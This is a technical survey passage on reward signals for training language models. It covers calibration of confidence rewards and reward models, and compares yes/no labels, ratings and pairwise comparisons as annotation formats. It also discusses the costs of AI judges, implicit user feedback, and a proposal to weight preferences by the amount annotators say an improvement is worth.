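Turtel et al. and Damani et al. both left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Suppose events of some kind happen 90% of the time, and the model samples two forecasts, 90% and 99%. Under the Brier reward, the 99% forecast scores 0.0099 higher than the other when the event happens and 0.1701 lower when it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.0081 lower. After dividing by the standard deviation, the 99% forecast gets +1 whenever the event happens and −1 whenever it doesn't. It now averages +0.8, so training would push the model towards it.

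### Several answers with a confidence for each

RLCR collects one confidence for one answer, which says little about the alternatives. In March 2026, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended it to a set of $K$ different answers. The reward is the number of correct answers in the set minus the average squared error of their confidences. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time, and measured the ECE of the first:

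| Task | Correctness, one answer | RLCR, one answer | Correctness, three answers | RLCR, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Short Python programs | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The extension worked well on medical diagnosis, where several diagnoses can be correct. Sets from RLCR contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from the single-answer version. But the first diagnosis in the set was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer version.

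The HotpotQA result is weaker. The three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, but the model strongly tended to give them confidences that added up to 100%. In principle the reward should have corrected this. Puri and colleagues think the model never tried lower totals often enough to learn that they brought a higher reward. In the programming row, the original method, RLCR with one answer, barely improved on the correctness reward.

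### Calibrating the probability of choosing an answer

RLCR trains a number that the model writes. A model also has a probability of choosing each answer, and training on correctness alone pushes that probability towards 100% for whichever answer is most often right. A small change to the reward prevents this. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) credits the change to Anthony Maio's open project eve-rlcd.

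Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of options, and option $a$ has probability $p_a$. It samples one option and earns

$$r_a = c_a - p_a$$

where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. Treating the reward as a constant, the policy gradient is the average of $r_a \nabla \log p_a$ over the options that the model might sample. Option $a$ comes up with probability $p_a$, and $p_a \nabla \log p_a$ equals $\nabla p_a$, so the average is

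$$\sum_a r_a \nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$$

This is half the gradient that would lower the Brier score summed over all options. If the first option is correct in 70% of similar cases, training now settles at a probability of 70% for it.

Antunes and colleagues don't use this reward. They can minimise the Brier score directly, without sampling noise, when the training data contain the right option. Reinforcement learning is useful when a developer sees only the result of the model's choice. If a model sends a legal document to one department, for instance, the developer learns whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been.

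### Do score gaps predict how often people agree?

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives a probability for a pair of responses, not for a single one. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore defines a model as calibrated if people prefer the first response in a fraction $p$ of the pairs given a probability of $p$.

A calibration test should take the response that the reward model favours and check how often people chose it. Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so if the test uses the model's probability for the first response, the outcome is always 1, and a well-calibrated 75% is counted as an error of 25 points. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that only a perfect predictor with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 could then have zero error.

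*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an early test of this kind, plotting accuracy against the score gap $\Delta$ alongside the curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ that a calibrated model would follow. Calibration was slightly worse for a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data than for one trained on helpfulness alone. Accuracy also fell when both responses had high scores, which is a concern because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such responses.

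Calibration over a whole dataset can also hide errors that cancel out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair. People had clearly opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. A manual analysis put most of these disagreements down to taste, for instance in length or format, or to vague prompts, rather than to mistakes. The table shows the average probability that three reward models gave to their favoured response in the first dataset:

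| Pairs | Skywork 27B | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on the winner | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| Most people call it a tie | 76% | 66% | 58% |

For ties, a reward model's predicted preference probability should ideally be close to 50%. But the gaps between its scores for two responses were similar whether people agreed or disagreed about the pair, even for models trained on every label. The score gap is therefore a poor indicator of whether a preference is widely shared, and a policy trained on it will favour one side of a real disagreement as firmly as it favours a consensus.

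*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a similar pattern. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation with human preference scores fell from 0.25 on 500 pairs to 0.11 on the 65% of those pairs with the most disagreement. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because the average human scores on disputed pairs are probably closer together, which makes them harder to rank.

One remedy is to train a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the AUROC for telling divisive pairs from agreed ones by 0.16. Another is to combine several reward models that represent different people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that if $k$ models copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen annotators, the share that prefers a response has an expected squared error of

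$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

where $p$ is the true share in the population. With 25 models, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. The proof assumes that each model copies its annotator perfectly, which is hard to achieve with the few labels that one person can provide.

### Correcting a reward model's confidence

If a reward model is consistently overconfident, the simplest fix is to divide all its score gaps by a constant, called a temperature, chosen on a small labelled set. At a temperature of 3, a gap of 3 becomes 1, and the implied probability falls from 95% to 73%. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one temperature shared by all benchmarks lowered an open judge model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.235–0.402 to 0.032–0.062.

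The corrected confidence was still a poor guide to which verdicts were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.59 on RewardBench and about 0.5, no better than chance, on two other benchmarks. A temperature reduces every gap by the same proportion, so it can correct the average level of confidence but can't make a judge more confident on easy pairs than on hard ones. In some reward models, though, the gaps are more informative. *WildReward* (2026) finds that accuracy rises with the score gap, so discarding pairs with small gaps filters out uncertain judgements. Among the reward models that *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests on RewardBench 2, the better-calibrated ones tend to be more accurate.

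A temperature makes no difference to GRPO when the raw scores are the reward, because normalisation cancels it. It matters when a developer converts scores into win probabilities for a method such as SPPO, or sends uncertain cases to a person. The temperature also needs checking whenever the data change. Antunes and colleagues fitted a temperature for their decision model on synthetic questions, and it cut the ECE on similar questions from 0.188 to 0.033. On a public dataset of user requests, the same temperature nearly doubled the log-loss, from 0.123 to 0.232. The policy's responses also change during reinforcement learning, so a temperature fitted before training may not suit those it writes by the end.

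## Asking people for yes/no labels, ratings or comparisons

Most reward models are trained on human labels. A developer can ask an annotator whether a response is acceptable, how good it is on a scale, or which of two responses is better. The choice affects how much each label costs, how much a model can learn from it, and how often annotators agree.

### When comparing beats scoring

Turning two ratings into a preference can discard information but can't add any, by the data-processing inequality from information theory. This would seem to imply that developers should always ask for ratings.

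This argument assumes that people compare two things by scoring both in their heads and reporting which scored higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, who earned 20 cents each. Each worker was randomly given either a form that asked for numbers or one that showed the same items in pairs and asked which had the larger number. The team then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors, treating a tie as half an error.

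| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Seconds per form, comparing / scoring | Seconds per answer, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 / 342 | 50 / 34 |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 / 181 | – |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 / 525 | 36 / 66 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 / 70 | 6 / 7 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 / 305 | 11 / 19 |
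| Pitch of sounds | 20% | 31% | 66 / 134 | 13 / 13 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 / 185 | 11 / 9 |

Comparing had the lower error rate in every task. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed. Comparisons of two distances were wrong 17% of the time, so each gave about 0.34 bits of information about which was longer. The order implied by two estimates was wrong 46% of the time and gave less than 0.005 bits. Both estimates came from the same worker, so differences in how generously workers score can't explain the higher error rate. People seem to compare things directly, without scoring them first. The follow-up paper *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the data-processing argument fails because the two kinds of answer have different random errors.

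Workers finished the comparison form faster in every task, but it asked for fewer answers. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reuses data from six of the experiments, imply that each item appeared in only one pair, so 20 search results made only 10 comparisons. The last column of the table corrects for this. Comparing was much faster per answer for spelling and distances, but slower for taglines and search results, the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's replies.

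A lower error rate doesn't settle the matter either, because a comparison carries at most one bit. Suppose a rating equals the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and a comparison reports which response is better after adding an error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ to the true difference. The aim is to estimate the gap between two responses from $n$ answers. With large $n$, the variance of the best estimate is:

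| Format | Responses almost equal | Responses $2\sigma_o$ apart |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ ratings, half for each response | $4\sigma_c^2/n$ | $4\sigma_c^2/n$ |
| $n$ comparisons | $1.6\sigma_o^2/n$ | $7.6\sigma_o^2/n$ |

Comparisons are better for nearly equal responses if $\sigma_o$ is less than 1.6 times $\sigma_c$. For responses that are far apart, $\sigma_o$ must be less than 0.72 times $\sigma_c$, because nearly everyone picks the same winner, so further comparisons add little information about the size of the gap.

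Shah and colleagues prove a more general result for $d$ items. With either format, the average squared error scales as $d/n$, so collecting more labels doesn't change which format is better. Their bounds are too wide to locate the threshold, since the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They recommend a pilot study that tries both formats on a few items with known answers and measures the noise.

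They also estimated the true values for three of the tasks from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, repeating this 100 times. For distances, the comparisons gave about half the squared error of the scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, the errors were about the same (0.358 against 0.350). The comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks, despite using half as many answers.

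These results may not carry over to language models. Response quality has no natural, familiar unit like miles or years, which probably makes ratings noisier. But comparing two long responses requires reading both, so reading may take up most of an annotator's time whatever the question.

### The same responses, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses lead to the same conclusion. One group of 13 workers rated individual responses from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. Combining three workers' judgements for each of 500 pairs gave these results:

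| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for about 59% of the pairs, but in most of these cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

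The ratings and comparisons still agree poorly. They matched on 40.6% of the pairs, while two unrelated sets of labels with the same overall frequencies would match on 33%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people look for different things in each format. In one example, workers comparing two responses preferred a dense one to a dull one, but other workers gave the dense response a lower rating because it ignored part of the instructions.

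Some of the disagreement has simpler causes. Different people supplied the ratings and the comparisons, and every response came from the same small model, Alpaca-7B, so many pairs were close in quality. The team also tried a third format, rating both responses side by side. The results differed from those of the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Both formats used the same 1-to-7 scale, so the difference between rating and comparing can't fully explain the disagreement.

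The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. The team trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, with GPT-3.5 supplying both kinds of labels, and used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared responses directly, the win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When they rated responses separately, the win rate rose by 5.0 points with the ratings model and 4.3 points with the comparisons model, too close to rank the two. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may overestimate their advantage over ratings.

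The human labels cost $1,000 for 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, or about 17 cents each, at a wage of $18 an hour. Labels from GPT-3.5 cost about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison, since the team ran each comparison in both orders. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority of three people on 60.5% of comparisons, and a fourth person agreed with the majority on 62.7%, counting half an agreement when only one side chose a tie. The model therefore agreed with the majority nearly as often as a person did, at about a thirteenth of the price per comparison, though neither rate was very high.

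### Training reward models on matched labels

A fair test of whether ratings or comparisons are more useful for training needs both for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released a dataset with both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Each annotator rated two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. Three to five annotators judged each pair.

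Here the formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the average preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is probably because the same person gave both labels in one sitting, whereas the 2023 study used separate groups. Comparisons still added some detail. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

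Agreement between annotators was moderate at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 on the raw preferences. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Removing dissenting votes is bound to increase agreement, so the final figure is a poor measure of how reliable a single annotator is. The filter also removes pairs on which people's tastes differ, and a reward model needs such pairs to learn when its predictions should be uncertain.

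The team then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B, using either regression on the ratings or a Bradley-Terry loss on the preferences. The table gives the models' RewardBench accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
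| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The best single-format models are only 0.3 points apart, so the format matters less than whether the loss uses the strength of preference as well as the winner. Combining the formats worked best, although the combined model also had more training and more labels than either format alone. Regression has a practical advantage because its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale, on which 4 is a perfectly helpful response. A developer can therefore apply one cut-off to all prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores don't allow.

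*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on 40 smaller models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, and found a much larger gap. Regression averaged 75.6% on RewardBench, compared with 62.6% for Bradley-Terry, and scored higher for 37 of the 40 models. Several Bradley-Terry models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

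Ahrabian and colleagues report that the gap is smaller for stronger models, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their own results don't follow this pattern:

| Base model | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1% | 72.3% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5% | 76.1% | 10.4 |
| Falcon3-10B | 85.9% | 57.7% | 28.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 61.9% | 60.8% | 1.1 |
| Falcon3-1B | 53.9% | 54.8% | −0.9 |

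Differences in the training recipes probably explain much of the average gap. The Bradley-Terry models trained for one pass over roughly 6,800 pairs, using only the winner of each. The regression models trained for two passes over ratings of five qualities, and the team then used preference data to choose how to weight the five. The team also found that Bradley-Terry training was unstable and overfitted. The results are a good reason to prefer ratings when the dataset is small and the base model is fairly small, but they are weak evidence that comparisons contain less information.

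### Yes/no answers about stated principles

A plain yes/no label is quick to give but doesn't show why the annotator liked or disliked a response. Thumbs-up labels, the kind KTO uses, have this weakness. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give each label a reason by marking whether a response meets one stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy of information. They chose yes/no over a five-point scale because annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, especially for narrow qualities. Annotators can agree more easily on whether a response is concise than on whether it is concise or very concise.

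They produced the labels from written feedback in four steps:

1. More than 7,000 annotators had written comments of 50 to 250 words on pairs of responses to about 40,800 prompts, with up to three comments per response.
2. A language model, DeepSeek V3, listed the principles behind each comment, quoted the words that supported each one, and marked it as met, not met or partly met.
3. The team dropped the partly met principles, which made up 13.8% of the total.
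4. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had mentioned something similar, as measured by a model that compares meanings.

The last step reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted labels, and a majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

A stricter match in the last step makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer of them. There is some evidence that this helps only up to a point, after which the loss of data does more harm than the noise did. A looser match kept 95,000 labels and a stricter one kept 11,000. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot the better of two difficult answers, the reward model scored 72.3% with the loose filter, 76.3% with the medium one and 73.7% with the strict one.

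The reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle, and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". The table compares this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between similar responses.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, trained only on helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes/no, many principles, tested only on accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |
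| Yes/no, many principles, suitable one for each test category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Most of the 7.4-point lead on JudgeBench depends on giving the model a suitable principle for each category of question. With one fixed principle, the lead is 2.0 points. The Bradley-Terry model can't take a principle as input, so the 7.4-point lead isn't due to yes/no labels alone. Choosing principles this way is useful if a developer knows what matters for each kind of prompt.

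The team also trained Qwen3-32B using a version that reasons before answering. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a chat benchmark with an automated judge, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training with the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model didn't reason first, so this comparison mixes the effect of the labels with that of a slower, more careful grader. The labels also take effort to collect, because each one starts as a paragraph that somebody wrote.

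### What an AI judge costs

A reward model that returns a score directly needs about as much computation as generating one token, and took less than 0.1 seconds per task in these tests. The judges that reason first took more than 10 seconds. The price of reasoning depends mostly on the model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues list market prices from September 2025, and the last column gives the cost, at those prices, of a judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each judgement.

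| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | A million judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | $0.018 | $0.072 | $108 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.40 | $2 | $2,800 |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | $6,600 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | $21,000 |

A million human labels at 17 cents each would cost about $170,000. Reinforcement learning can easily need that many, since 1,000 steps with 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt produce about a million responses. So developers usually have people label a small sample and use those labels to train or check a judge, which then grades everything else.

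The price of labeling also affects the choice of format. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so averaging several ratings per response to reduce noise may still cost less than having people compare every pair.

### Free signals from users

Chatbot users give feedback without being asked, for instance by copying, sharing or skipping an answer. These signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems. The data contain no definite negatives, because a satisfied user may read an answer without copying it. There is also selection bias, because some kinds of answer prompt more actions than others, even when users like them equally.

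Let $y$ be the chance that a user is satisfied with an answer and $t$ the chance that a satisfied user copies it. The user then copies it with probability $yt$, and the chance that a user who didn't copy it was satisfied anyway is

$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of casual replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, 5% of the casual replies they like, and nothing they dislike. They therefore copy 30% of factual answers and 3% of casual replies, so a reward model that treats copying as success would rate factual answers ten times as highly. If it counts uncopied responses as failures, users liked 43% of the "failed" factual answers and 59% of the "failed" casual replies. A policy trained on such rewards might learn to write what people tend to copy, such as lists and code, instead of what helps them.

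The proposed method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate $y$ and another to estimate $t$. It uses the formula to estimate the probability that each uncopied answer satisfied the user, and trains the first network on these probabilities instead of treating all uncopied answers as failures. It then alternates between updating the probabilities and updating the networks to improve both.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the probabilities are already correct. This condition is hard to meet, because the developer can learn only the product $yt$ from the copying rate. A 30% rate could mean that 60% of users are satisfied and half of those copy, or that 50% are satisfied and 60% of those copy. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs other data, such as answers from a sample of users asked directly. The experiments don't resolve this, because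 the team simulated user behaviour from datasets with known labels. For now, free signals seem safest as a supplement to a smaller set of direct labels.

### The argument that comparisons are the wrong data

Comparisons are usually easier to give than ratings, and with strengths attached they train reward models about equally well. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that they nevertheless leave out something that training needs. The argument has three premises:

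1. Training trades prompts off against each other. A model has to stay close to its starting point and has a limited number of parameters, so improving its answers to some prompts can make others worse.
2. The right trade depends on how much each improvement matters. Correcting a dangerous medical answer may be worth more than polishing the style of a hundred others.
3. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't reveal how much an improvement matters. The medical correction and the stylistic one each count as one win.

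No training algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the best model. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better medical answer, the other writes the better poem, and they are otherwise the same. One developer cares more about medicine and another cares more about poetry, but they agree on which medical answer and which poem is better. They therefore supply identical comparisons, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

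As evidence for the first premise, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation pairs through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than at the start. This confirms that training makes some cases worse, though overfitting could produce the same pattern even if improving some cases didn't require making others worse.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

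Their remedy is to ask annotators the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If $w$ is that amount, the new training loss for a pair is

$$L = \Big(\beta\big[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big] - w\Big)^2$$

where $h$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. This is the IPO loss with a target that depends on the pair. An improvement worth $5 gets a target five times as large as one worth $1.

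Five annotators, paid about $15 an hour on average, labelled more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only picking a winner. If that estimate is right, the extra information adds very little to the cost of labelling, but nobody timed the work. On a small set of shared pairs, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

The first experiment tested the trade-off. Annotators labelled the responses of two artificial models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the new method favoured the model they preferred (or an equally good one) 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods gave different results in 48 trials. The team had piloted several designs and chose to expand this one after seeing promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

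The second experiment replaced people with a reward model. Training on its exact score differences raised average reward 50% more than training on the winners alone. This setting is ideal for the method because the labels contain no human noise and are on the same scale as the final test.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human labels. Except in the last row, the figures show how often the trained model's probabilities favoured the response the annotator preferred.

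| Test | DPO | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amount offered | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As expected from the argument, the new method does better on important pairs and worse on style. But both models barely beat chance across all pairs, and the results vary a lot with the training settings. With a smaller $\beta$, the first row becomes 50.0% and 65.0%. With a larger $\beta$, both methods score 34.0%, well below chance, which suggests that the test set was small or the training unreliable.

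### How far the argument goes

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no algorithm succeeds for every possible preference and every possible pair of models, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary methods fail or how serious the failures are. In the first experiment, DPO favoured an acceptable model five times out of six without any information about amounts.

When several people judge each pair of responses, the share who agree also gives some information about how much better one response is, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets have only one judgement per pair, and that choice frequencies measure the wrong thing. Nearly everyone would choose to correct either an obvious spelling mistake or a dangerous dose, so the frequencies would be similar even though the dose matters far more. This reply is convincing for clear-cut cases, where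 agreement can't rise much further, but the frequencies still help with less obvious improvements.

The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. An annotator could instead say which of two improvements matters more when each is to a response to a different prompt. For example, someone might prefer correcting the medical answer to correcting 100 spelling mistakes, but not to correcting 1,000. That places the value of the medical correction between 100 and 1,000 spelling corrections without the annotator having to name an amount. Whitfill and Slocum derive their own numerical scores from a developer's preferences between whole models, which are also comparisons. So their argument shows that developers ask for the wrong comparisons, but it doesn't rule out comparisons in general. Nobody seems to have tested whether annotators answer more reliably when they compare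 improvements across prompts or when they name an amount.

Money also has problems as a scale. An annotator who has no use for medical advice may offer little for a correct answer, and the offer may not account for harm to others. Wealthier annotators may offer more for everything. Dividing each person's offers by the standard deviation of those offers corrects for this, but it also removes a real difference if one annotator saw prompts that mattered more. The offers were also hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found little difference between real and hypothetical offers. The theory concerns a single developer's preferences, while the labels come from five people with their own priorities.

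On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with a 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on winners. This result is weaker than it sounds, because only the first model had seen the scale on which both were tested. DPO also tends to widen score gaps without limit, which greatly increases squared error even if the gaps are in the right order. The result does show that the amounts are partly predictable. To find out whether winners alone reveal importance, a better test would compare how well each model *ranks* the pairs by amount.

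Accurate ratings of how much a correction matters help only if the training algorithm preserves them, and GRPO's normalisation does not. If a medical correction is worth 100 and a stylistic one 0.2, GRPO gives a group of two answers advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases. A developer who pays for this information and wants training to reflect it would have to drop the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, or weight the prompts in some other way.
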